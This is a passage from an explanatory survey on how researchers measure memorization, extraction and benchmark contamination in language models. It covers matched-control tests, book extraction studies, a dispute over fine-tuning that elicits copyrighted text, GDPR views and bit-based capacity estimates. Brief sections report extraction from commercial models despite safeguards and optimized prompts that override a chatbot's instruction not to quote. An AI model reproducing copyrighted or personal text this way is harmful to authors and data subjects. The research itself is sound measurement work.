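The remedy is to compare each candidate text with matched controls, which are non-members chosen to resemble it in source, format and length. The researcher scores the candidate and the controls by exactly the same procedure, for instance by calculating p. With N controls, the candidate s gets what statisticians call a conformal p-value:

p-value(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

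If the model never saw the candidate, the candidate's score comes from the same distribution as the controls' scores, so it is equally likely to land at any rank and will seldom land near the top. If four of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the p-value is (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05.

The researcher decides beforehand what false-positive rate, α, is acceptable. The threshold follows from it:

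K = α × (N + 1), rounded down

threshold = the K-th highest control score

A candidate counts as memorized only if its score is strictly above the threshold. With 99 controls and α = 5%, K is 5, so the candidate has to beat the fifth-highest control. A researcher who wants a rate below 1% needs more than 99 controls.

This comparison handles the word-for-word prompt without a special rule. With that prompt, the controls score as high as the training passages, so the threshold rises until no passage exceeds it. The same happens with anything else that raises scores for seen and unseen text alike, such as stock phrasing.

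The guarantee depends on how good the controls are. Some authors have no new work to use as a control. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a researcher testing the Sherlock Holmes stories has to use other unseen mysteries and make a weaker claim. A supposed control may also quote the training data, though this usually makes the test too strict. A text that fails the test may still be in the weights.

#### Ten tokens and fifty tokens on Wikipedia

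Cooper and colleagues used the test to see how much the length of a match matters. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all of which were in OLMo 2's training data. As controls, they took 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model a 50-token prefix from each passage, and it continued the text by greedy decoding.

| Length of the ending | Training passages reproduced exactly | False-positive floor |
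|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

The floor is the rate at which the same procedure flags text the model can't have memorized. For ten-token endings, the floor is about 24% of the rate for training passages, so ordinary prediction could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction. For 50-token endings, the floor comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

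Shorter endings produce more matches, but those matches are weaker evidence of memorization. When the researchers used probabilities instead of greedy decoding and held false positives to about 0.1%, they could attribute 2.64% of the 50-token endings to memorization but only 1.06% of the ten-token ones. Many unseen ten-token endings were easy to predict, so a training passage could be counted as memorized only if the model gave its ending a probability near 1.

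The controls are slightly newer than the training passages, and a difference in dates spoiled an older Wikipedia test set for membership inference. The 50-token result still seems reliable, because the gap here is a few years at most and an exact match of 50 tokens is a much more specific sign than a slightly lower loss.

### How much of a book is in the model, and how much comes out

The conformal test doesn't apply to a single book, because one book is not a sample from a population. Cooper and colleagues instead compared four books that were in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books of a pair and set the threshold at the highest score in the newer one. Before scoring, they removed quotations from older sources. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes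 Poe's "The Raven", which was surely in the model's training data.

| Book in the training data | Share memorized | Share with the threshold raised 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | almost none (one suffix) | not given |

The thresholds were tiny, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, but a probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens is a geometric average of about 38% per token. The model did not exceed that average on any 50 tokens of the author's own prose in the newer books, although it did through most of *The Da Vinci Code*.

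One newer book is limited evidence for setting a threshold, and its maximum score doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate. An older novel might also score higher because its sentences are more predictable. But the results change only moderately when the threshold rises 100,000-fold, so the choice of control can't account for most of them. The method also doesn't flag a book merely because it is old. *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, was in the training data like the other older novels, yet its scores almost entirely overlap with those of Finder's newer novel.

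Most of this memorized text would never appear in an output. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹. At 1,000 attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a user could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% if up to five tokens in each suffix may differ.

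Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that researchers call a text "extractably memorized" only if its score beats the matched controls and a user could almost certainly get it out within a realistic number of attempts. Whether extraction is realistic depends on the method as well as the budget, since a more systematic search than random sampling can find some improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 samples. The distinction still matters, because the 12.3% figure is relevant to what users will see and the 68.5% figure to what the weights contain.

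#### Commercial models

These calculations require access to a model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. They also leave out the safeguards companies put around their products. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 by comparing their outputs directly with the books, counting only long stretches of near-verbatim text. It recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

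Harry Potter was unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. They also used different settings for each model, so the four percentages can't be used to rank the companies. The results do show that safeguards did not reliably stop the models from outputting long memorized passages. The researchers notified the companies and waited 90 days before publishing.

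### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

The length of a match was publicly disputed in 2026. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that fine-tuning could make GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduce up to 85% to 90% of some copyrighted books. (The lead author, Xinyue Liu, is not the Liu who led the retraining experiments.) The researchers fine-tuned each model to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave it summaries of passages from other books. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led to the reproduction of text by more than 30 unrelated authors. The longest unbroken verbatim stretch was over 460 words.

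The headline percentages come from a measure called book memorization coverage. It works as follows:

1. Divide a book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and have GPT-4o summarize each one.
2. Have the fine-tuned model write 100 passages from each summary.
3. Find every run of five or more consecutive words that a passage shares with any part of the book.
4. Remove runs of five or more words that were already in the prompt, and discard any leftover piece shorter than five words.
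5. Count the share of the book's words that at least one remaining run covers.

Average coverage was about 49% for books by authors other than the one used in fine-tuning, and 35% for books by the same author. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7%.

#### Cooper's criticism

Cooper, who worked on the book studies described above, published a critique in September 2026 after people involved in copyright suits asked about the paper. Cooper objects to the coverage figure, but accepts that the long stretches are real extraction and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning can reveal a lot of memorized text.

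Five words is far fewer than 37. The procedure also creates many opportunities for chance matches, because the 100 passages per excerpt total about 100 times the length of the book, and a run counts wherever in the book it occurs. The Wikipedia test found a substantial false-positive rate for ten-token endings, even though these are about seven words long and had to appear in exactly the right place. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Cooper found coverage of 20% to 51% without any stretch of more than 20 words matching the excerpt in question.

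The summaries are also a problem because they are about half as long as the excerpts and follow the original order, so they supply names, events and often distinctive words. Cooper invents a summary in which Frodo and his companion Sam decide late one night to go down to the marsh. A model that writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" may match eight words of the book just by following instructions. The removal step doesn't catch this because no five of those words appear in a row in the summary.

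Cooper wanted a matched comparison that ran the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models on computer-generated stories rather than real novels. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* fell to 19.4%, which they took as evidence that the real novels had reactivated memories from earlier training. But this control changes the fine-tuning data, not whether the model had seen the test book. Training on real novels might also make a model better at writing like a novelist, which would produce more accidental matches.

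Cooper also disputes that the output could replace the books. A "covered" book consists of fragments scattered through other text, and a user would need the original to write the summaries and put the fragments in order. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o text alone cost about $11,500.

#### What the paper now contains

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. But the current text of their paper differs from the passages Cooper quotes and includes some of the information Cooper found missing. It does not mention the critique.

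It now gives the lengths of the matches, which largely support Cooper. Of the covered words, 77% were in runs of five to nine words when the model was tested on an author it had not been fine-tuned on, and 90% when it was tested on the same author. Runs of 50 words or more accounted for 5.6% and 1.7%, respectively.

Liu and colleagues also estimated chance overlap in two ways. Average coverage was 0.9% when they compared books with unrelated books, and 11.1% when they compared books with text the models had generated for an unrelated book. Both figures are well below the main results, so common phrases can't fully explain those results. But a summary of an unrelated book doesn't contain the right names and events, so this control doesn't address the leakage problem.

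To address that problem, they tested whether excerpts whose summaries shared more with the original yielded longer matches. The matches were not noticeably longer, and every correlation was within 0.09 of zero. This is useful evidence about the longest match for each excerpt, but much weaker evidence about the five-word runs that Cooper suspects, which make up most of the coverage.

Some individual results hold up despite this. In GPT-4o's output for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of the book, which neither chance nor a summary could plausibly produce. So there is strong evidence that fine-tuning brings out long memorized passages, but the average coverage figures are too high by an unknown amount. Running the same procedure on recent books would help estimate the excess.

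### Personal data

All of these tests look for wording, so they can miss personal facts that a model has learned. A model that has learned someone's date of birth can give it in a new sentence or another language, and a 50-token test would not detect it because the date is only a few tokens long. A matched comparison could still help, since the conformal test doesn't require a long text. A researcher could compare how often the model gives the right date of birth for people in its training data and for similar people who aren't in it.

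European regulators have had to decide what leaks of this kind mean for the model as a whole. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so a great deal depends on whether a trained model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, answered in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. According to the EDPB (2024), one can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and authorities should assess each case. Two likelihoods both have to be insignificant:

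- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- that such data would come out in response to queries, whether or not the user was trying to get it.

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* explains that developers who want to rely on anonymity should document their evaluation of these risks.

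This test suits personal data better than a word count does, because it concerns whether information about a person can come out in any form. Like probabilistic extraction, it treats leakage as a matter of likelihood and effort. But it sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and Hayes and colleagues didn't set one either. An assessor would also need a baseline, since a model can correctly guess some facts about people who were never in its training data.

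Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had taken a very different position in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). According to a summary on the legal site datenrecht.ch, the authority held that a language model stores no personal data, so merely storing the model is not "processing" under the GDPR. It reasoned that a trained model lacks the "necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). The authority did not deny that a chatbot might output personal data.

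Whether a model itself contains personal data matters to anyone who wants their data removed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, Hamburg's data protection authority holds that people can request access, correction or deletion for a system's inputs and outputs. That seems to exclude the weights, so a company might satisfy a request with a filter. If the model does contain personal data, a filter may not be enough.

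The law firm VISCHER (2024) took a position in between. In its view, a model contains only the few personal facts that it memorized because they occurred often in the training data, and it takes a prompt to retrieve them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application. This view fits the extraction results better than Hamburg's does. Researchers have recovered long passages from some models with short prompts, so it is hard to argue that weights never hold specific training content. However, Hamburg's argument also concerned the legal meaning of personal data.

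The Hamburg authority may no longer hold its original view. A German legal statement on the website of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU, 2025) cites two independent sources who said the authority expressly abandoned it at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training, so this account is second-hand.

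## Measuring how much information a model stores about a text

An extraction test gives a yes-or-no result for each passage. But a model's weights may store only part of a passage, or store it too weakly for any prompt to extract it. Some researchers therefore measure memorization in bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

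### From probabilities to bits

Suppose two people have copies of the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text. Words that the model predicts well need very little spelling out, because the receiver's copy makes the same predictions. With the best possible code, a token with probability p costs:

bits = −log₂ p

If a model gives "time" a 95% probability after "once upon a", the word takes about 0.07 bits to encode, while "midnight", at 1%, takes about 6.6 bits. Training loss is the same quantity with a different base of logarithm, so a model that gets better at predicting a text also gets better at compressing it.

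The number of bits needed to encode a passage is the sum of the bits needed for each token. If a model gives each token in a fifty-token passage a probability of 25%, encoding the passage takes 2 bits per token, or 100 bits in total. If another model gives each token 95%, it takes about 4 bits in total. The second model has information that shortens the encoding by 96 bits, but this difference alone doesn't show whether the information is about the passage or about English in general.

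Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that training a model isn't literally like creating a ZIP file. A ZIP file gives back everything exactly, whereas a model preserves only some of its training texts with high fidelity.

### Subtracting what general patterns explain

*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris et al., first released in May 2025 and presented at a conference in 2026) proposes a way to split the saving in two. It defines generalization as the information a model has about the process that produced its data, and unintended memorization as the information it has about the particular dataset. To separate them, it uses a second model, the reference model, to represent general patterns. The reference model need not be a retrained copy of the first.

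unintended memorization of x = bits to encode x with the reference model − bits to encode x with both models available

When both models are available, the encoder uses whichever gives x the higher probability, so the result is never negative. If the fifty-token passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 4 with the trained one, the trained model has memorized 96 bits of it.

A reference model that can multiply also encodes the answer to 2^100 in few bits, so the difference is close to zero even if the trained model recalled the answer. The measure captures whether general patterns could have supplied the information, not how the model reached its output.

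### Random data and the capacity of a model

Random data has no patterns to learn, so anything a model stores about a particular random sequence is memorization. Storing a sequence of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total, and no encoding rule can lower that average.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) illustrates how this baseline works. It tests a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train instead of changing the whole model, on random sequences that also have a baseline of 704 bits. Before training, the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode one of these sequences, because it had learned to predict real language. Training reduced this to about 840 bits even for random sequences outside the training data, because the adapter had learned what random tokens look like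 in general. On the largest dataset, no training sequence fell below 704 bits, so the measured memorization was zero.

Morris and colleagues trained models on more and more random data until the total number of bits stored stopped rising. They took this maximum, about 3.6 bits per parameter, as the model's capacity. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 252 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be less than 0.02 bits per token, so it could have memorized only a small part of its data. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. A low average also doesn't rule out memorization of a particular text, because a model doesn't spread its capacity evenly. For example, Llama 3.1 70B stored nearly all of the first Harry Potter book.

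Other researchers have obtained lower figures with other kinds of data. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) used facts consisting of a name, an attribute and a value. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used examples with random labels, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random strings of zeros and ones.

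| Study | What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts | 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in added weights | 2.0 on one model (a lower bound) |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | 0.5 to 1 |

The estimates differ partly because the methods differ. Nguyen and colleagues counted a string only once the model predicted 90% of it correctly, which leaves out strings the model only partly memorized. Estimates also depend on training time. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure fell from 2 bits to 1 when models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000.

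In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is a fixed number of bits per parameter. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, using up to 40,000 passes through the data and a long search for the best training settings. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the width the model needed grew only logarithmically. They attribute the earlier, linear results to short training and limited tuning. However, their parameter count leaves out the table that holds a row of numbers for each token, and this table grew with the number of facts, so their result doesn't show that total storage per parameter can grow without limit. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is best read as a rough estimate for one family of models and one way of training them.

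Models can also get faster at memorizing as they train. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on one set of random strings and then switched to a new set. The models learned the second set much faster, and the largest one-layer model memorized some strings after a single exposure. If language models behave similarly, a text that appears once, late in training, may be more likely to be memorized than the same text near the start.

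When Morris and colleagues trained models on growing amounts of ordinary text, the models memorized until they reached capacity. With still more data, unintended memorization fell and the models began to generalize, plausibly because a model with no room to store texts separately can lower its loss further only by storing patterns that many texts share. Membership inference also became harder as the data outgrew the model's capacity, which fits the weak results on large models.

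### An artificial language with known rules

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) uses a tiny artificial language that has patterns, unlike random data, but few enough to list, unlike ordinary text. The language has 60 tokens, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every sentence contains one token from each of A to E, in that order, with a U token at the beginning or the end.

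A model that has learned nothing gives all 60 tokens the same probability in each of the six positions, so a sentence costs:

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

A model that knows the rules perfectly, but not which sentences were in its training data, chooses among 2 × 10⁶ equally likely sentences:

log₂(2,000,000) = 20.93 bits

The difference is −14.51 bits, and this is the most that the rules can save. If the training sentences cost less than this on average, the model must have memorized something about them. (A single sentence could beat the baseline by luck, if the model happened to favour it over others.)

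The training data contained half of the 100,000 possible A-to-E combinations, each with all 20 placements of a U token, for a million sentences. A model that had memorized exactly these sentences would need log₂(1,000,000) = 19.93 bits for each. Even perfect memorization therefore saves only one more bit on average, and the model would do terribly on all other grammatical sentences because it would give them almost no probability.

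Wang and colleagues trained three small models of different sizes. Early in training, the scores for training sentences and unseen sentences fell together towards −14.51 in all three. The smallest model's scores stayed near that value. In the middle model, the scores for the two groups moved moderately apart. In the largest, the scores for training sentences fell further below −14.51, while unseen sentences needed many more bits than before. Late in training, the middle model compressed about 88% of the training sentences better than a typical unseen one, and the largest did so for nearly all of them.

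Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that models memorize first and generalize only when they run out of capacity. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed the same models through training. The artificial language also has very simple rules, which a model can learn long before it has memorized a million sentences.

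### Why English has no such baseline

Nobody can write down the process that produced the English on the web, so the number of bits that perfect general knowledge of it would save can't be calculated. Researchers use a reference model to estimate that number instead, and the estimate depends on which model they choose.

If a trained model needs 4 bits to encode a 50-token passage and a reference model needs 100, the measured memorization is 96 bits. A stronger reference model might give each token a probability of 50% and need only 50 bits, which lowers the figure to 46. If the reference model was also trained on the passage and can recite it equally well, the figure is zero. The measurement therefore counts some general knowledge as memorization when the reference model is weak, and misses memorization when the reference model was trained on the same text.

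*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) also notes that in any score comparing a model with a reference, a higher probability can reflect a better grasp of reusable structure, exposure to the particular text, or both. Matched controls do not remove the dependence on a baseline. As Cooper and colleagues put it, a claim of memorization is always relative to some baseline of predictability.

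### Searching for a short prompt

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, tried to avoid the reference model with a measure they hoped courts could understand. Their adversarial compression ratio is:

ACR = number of tokens in the text ÷ number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly

They count a training text as memorized if the ratio is above 1. For example, they found a four-token prompt for the twelve tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question", a ratio of 3. The prompts are usually gibberish. A program starts with five random tokens and repeatedly adjusts them to make the target text more likely. If it succeeds, it tries again with one fewer token, and if it fails, it tries again with five more.

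The method has one clear advantage over giving a model the start of a passage, because it can still bring out a text that the model has been instructed not to give. A chatbot instructed not to give famous quotations will refuse ordinary requests for them. Schwarzschild and colleagues brought out one quotation by adding two tokens to a request when there was no such instruction, and they needed nearly the same number when there was.

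In their checks, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations and some sentences from Wikipedia. They never found a prompt shorter than the text it had to reproduce when that text was random tokens or news sentences published after the models were trained, and concluded that the method was robust against false positives.

Cooper and colleagues later found a counterexample, a remark Jalen Brunson made in 2026. Its ratio was 1.05, compared with 1.21 for the Wayne Gretzky line, and its prompt contained several words from the remark. They had relaxed the criterion for success because, in 11 of 16 runs, the original program marked prompts as successful that did not make the model output the text. The remark shows that 1 is not a safe threshold, although a single text that barely passes a relaxed test doesn't discredit every high ratio. Choosing a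 better threshold would require unseen texts for comparison.

Counting tokens instead of bits may be part of the problem. The model tested, Llama 2, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token in a prompt can carry about 15 bits, and 22 tokens can carry about 330. If ordinary prose takes around 3 bits per token to encode with the model, a 23-token remark takes about 70 bits. A short prompt can therefore have room to encode much of a text, even if the weights don't store it.

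The ratio is also misleading when a model computes its output. A prompt such as "2^100 =" is much shorter than the eleven-token answer, so the answer would count as memorized even if the model had calculated it. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, a request to count from 1 to 1,000, but consider it outside the scope of their method, which they designed mainly for creative works.

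### Comparing the real opening with unrelated ones

The prior-aware metric of February 2026 uses the model as its own reference. For an opening p and a continuation s, a passage counts as memorized if it meets two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n

Here P(s | p) is the probability of the ending after the real opening, and P(s) is its average probability after random openings. The first condition requires the passage to be reasonably easy to extract, and the second filters out generic endings.

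*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* estimated P(s) with 5,000 random openings. The name of Leon Jaworski, the Watergate special prosecutor, was only 3 times as likely after its real opening as after a random one, a difference of about 1.6 bits. The end of a product listing for a computer power supply was 1,560 times as likely, a difference of about 10.6 bits. In a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% of the easily extracted ones had common continuations.

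This removes one kind of generalization, but not continuations that follow from their openings by a rule. The digits of 2^100, for example, are very unlikely after a random opening and very likely after a question asking for them, so the metric would count them as memorized even if the model had computed them. The threshold n is also a judgement. The researchers set it separately for each model, using continuations they knew to be easy to predict, and it doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

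### Turning bits into a verdict

Measuring in bits captures partial memorization, which a test for word-for-word matches misses. But there is no agreed number of bits at which a judge should find that a model contains a copy, or a data protection authority should find that it is not anonymous. Schwarzschild (2024) acknowledged this limit of the compression ratio in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, writing that in court the ratio would be one piece of evidence and not a test that could decide a case.

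The number of bits is also a poor guide to harm. A date of birth is one of about 30,000 possible days, so a model needs only about 15 bits to memorize one. It might store 96 bits about a page of website boilerplate without hurting anyone.

A court could still set a threshold for one kind of text, but it would also have to choose the reference model. An author suing a developer would have reason to propose a weak reference model, because that makes more of the text look memorized, and the developer would have reason to propose a strong one.

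## Testing whether a benchmark score reflects ability or exposure

Researchers usually give a model a mathematics test to estimate how well it would do on other problems of the same kind. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021, has 1,319 test questions for this purpose. The estimate is fair only if the model wasn't trained on those questions. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when a model's training data included its test questions or something close to them.

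Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, express the problem as a gap:

gap = expected score on the benchmark − expected score on tasks with contamination excluded as far as possible

If a model scores 85% on a benchmark but would score 80% on equally hard questions it had not been exposed to, exposure raised its score by 5 points. Researchers can't observe the 80% directly, so they have to estimate it.

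Whether a model can recite a test question is a poor guide to the gap between its benchmark score and its performance on new questions. A model that has memorized a question may also be able to solve any other question like it, in which case the gap is zero. Another model may have no test questions to recite because it learned from material that helps with the test but contains none of them. Contamination research therefore looks mainly at whether a score carries over to new cases.

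### Overlap filters

Developers usually try to prevent contamination by deleting training text that overlaps with a benchmark. To find overlaps, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveys the procedures that leading developers have published and finds that nearly all compare strings in this way.

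These filters take little compute, but they don't always catch even exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which the model's developers had reported a score. The developers have since fixed the error. Filters that compare strings also miss reworded questions, and a dishonest developer can get around them.

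Without access to the training data, outsiders must rely on indirect evidence. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* applied two methods to the same 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. A web search flagged 13.8% of the questions as contaminated. A recall test, in which six models tried to fill in a hidden word or wrong answer option, flagged 72.5% on average. But a fluent reader can often guess a missing word, and the study compared its results with random guessing instead of with questions the models had never seen. The 72.5% is therefore probably much too high, and neither figure measures how much exposure raised the models' scores.

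### Writing a new test to match the old one

The most direct way to estimate the gap is to write a second test that is as hard as the first and keep it private. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024; not the Zhang who led the counterfactual memorization study) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

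The comparison works only if the two tests are equally difficult, so they checked this in several ways:

- They matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers.
- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, and chance would give 20%.
- They timed people on both tests. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones.
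- They ran two old models whose training data predated GSM8K. Both did about equally well on the two tests.

Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower, and the Phi and Mistral model families did worse on them at nearly every size. The best models of the time showed little or no drop. Even models with a large drop could solve many new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half.

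Models that gave the GSM8K test questions a higher probability tended to have a larger gap, which suggests that some had partly memorized the test. But the Llemma models had almost no gap, even though they gave the questions a high probability and their public training data contained a few of them. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although it gave the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training exposed it to the right chains of reasoning without the questions themselves. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training data that resembles a benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on it.

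### Changing the names and numbers

Writing a new test by hand is slow. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, automated the process in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to get 5,000 questions. Every version of a question took the same steps to solve, so a model that had learned the method should do equally well on all of them.

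Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, most of which scored higher on the original questions than on the typical set of variants. Changing the numbers in a question lowered accuracy more than changing the names, which made little difference. Adding one irrelevant statement lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They suggested that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead copied reasoning steps from their training data.

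Later work has weakened that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison of originals and variants on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights. They pointed out that a model's results on 50 versions of one question are not independent, since if one version is hard for the model, the others probably are too. When their analysis accounted for differences in difficulty between questions, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

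They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had meant to keep the ranges similar. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

numbers 12 and 300: 1.08 + 2.48 = 3.56

numbers 48 and 950: 1.68 + 2.98 = 4.66

The difference in number size explained the result for half of the eight models. These models may have been worse at arithmetic with longer numbers, a problem that Zhang and colleagues had avoided by matching the size of the answers. The reanalysis doesn't rule out a gap in the other models, because a real drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original questions. It also didn't re-examine the irrelevant statements.

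*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on the same 100 questions. The stronger models handled rewording and format changes well. All four did badly when the questions included conflicting instructions or an impossible premise, but those failures have little to do with contamination. The rewording test kept the original numbers and answers, so a model that had memorized an answer could still have given it.

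When altering a question lowers a model's accuracy, the reason may be unclear. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the inputs of 19 programming benchmarks and measured how sharply eight models' performance fell. They note that a sharp fall can mean that a model memorized the original, or that it never learned the subject well enough to handle the variant. Performance fell unusually little on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that researchers had often suspected of leaking into training data.

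### Using questions newer than the model

A question written after a model was trained can't have been in its training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers keep updating their questions. But new questions may be easier or harder than old ones, so a lower score on them doesn't necessarily indicate contamination. The next model may also soon be trained on them. And a new question can closely resemble an old one. Programming contests, for example, often reuse a known algorithm with a new story.

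### Contaminating a model on purpose

All of these methods infer contamination from a finished model. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch on data they had contaminated themselves. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, to the training data of models with 34 million to 344 million parameters.

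With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed either the problems' wording or their numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of contamination. The gains came from memorizing the text, and the models had learned no mathematics that they could use elsewhere.

Even a single copy of the test in the training data reduced the models' loss on it. For nearly all the models, the loss fell below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated an uncontaminated model could reach with unlimited computing power. But one copy barely changed the score. Exposure to a test can therefore have a measurable effect on a model without giving it any real advantage on that test.

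Other choices changed the effect:

- **More training**: training for longer on fresh text diluted the contamination and made it less useful.
- **Practice problems**: fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test for models with fewer than ten copies and raised it for models with more, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorized.
- **Randomness**: making the choice of each token more random roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by up to 40 times. One wrong token can throw a model off a memorized solution.

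These models were too small to solve competition problems, so memorizing was the only way they could score well. A larger model might learn something general from the same copies. The share of test data in training was also very high. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. Reaching 2% of a 15-trillion-token dataset would take more than 200,000 copies.

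### Duplicates in different words

Training on copies of a test did not help the small models with reworded versions of it. Spiesberger and colleagues studied the reverse, where the training data contains the reworded version and the test contains the original.

They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that has the same underlying algorithm or logical structure as a test item, so that learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The wording, the story and even the programming language can differ. They call training on such items soft contamination.

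For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the training data contained such a function in another programming language. In a less obvious case, the exercise is to find the stretch of a string of 0s and 1s where 0s most outnumber 1s, and the training data contained the problem of finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

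#### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of the text from Olmo 3's main training and all of the data from its later fine-tuning, about 260 gigabytes in total:

1. They used a model to turn every training item and every test question into a list of numbers, such that items with similar content get similar lists.
2. For each test question, they picked out the training items with the most similar lists.
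3. They had a Gemini model judge whether each of these was a semantic duplicate, and a stronger Gemini model check the pairs it flagged.

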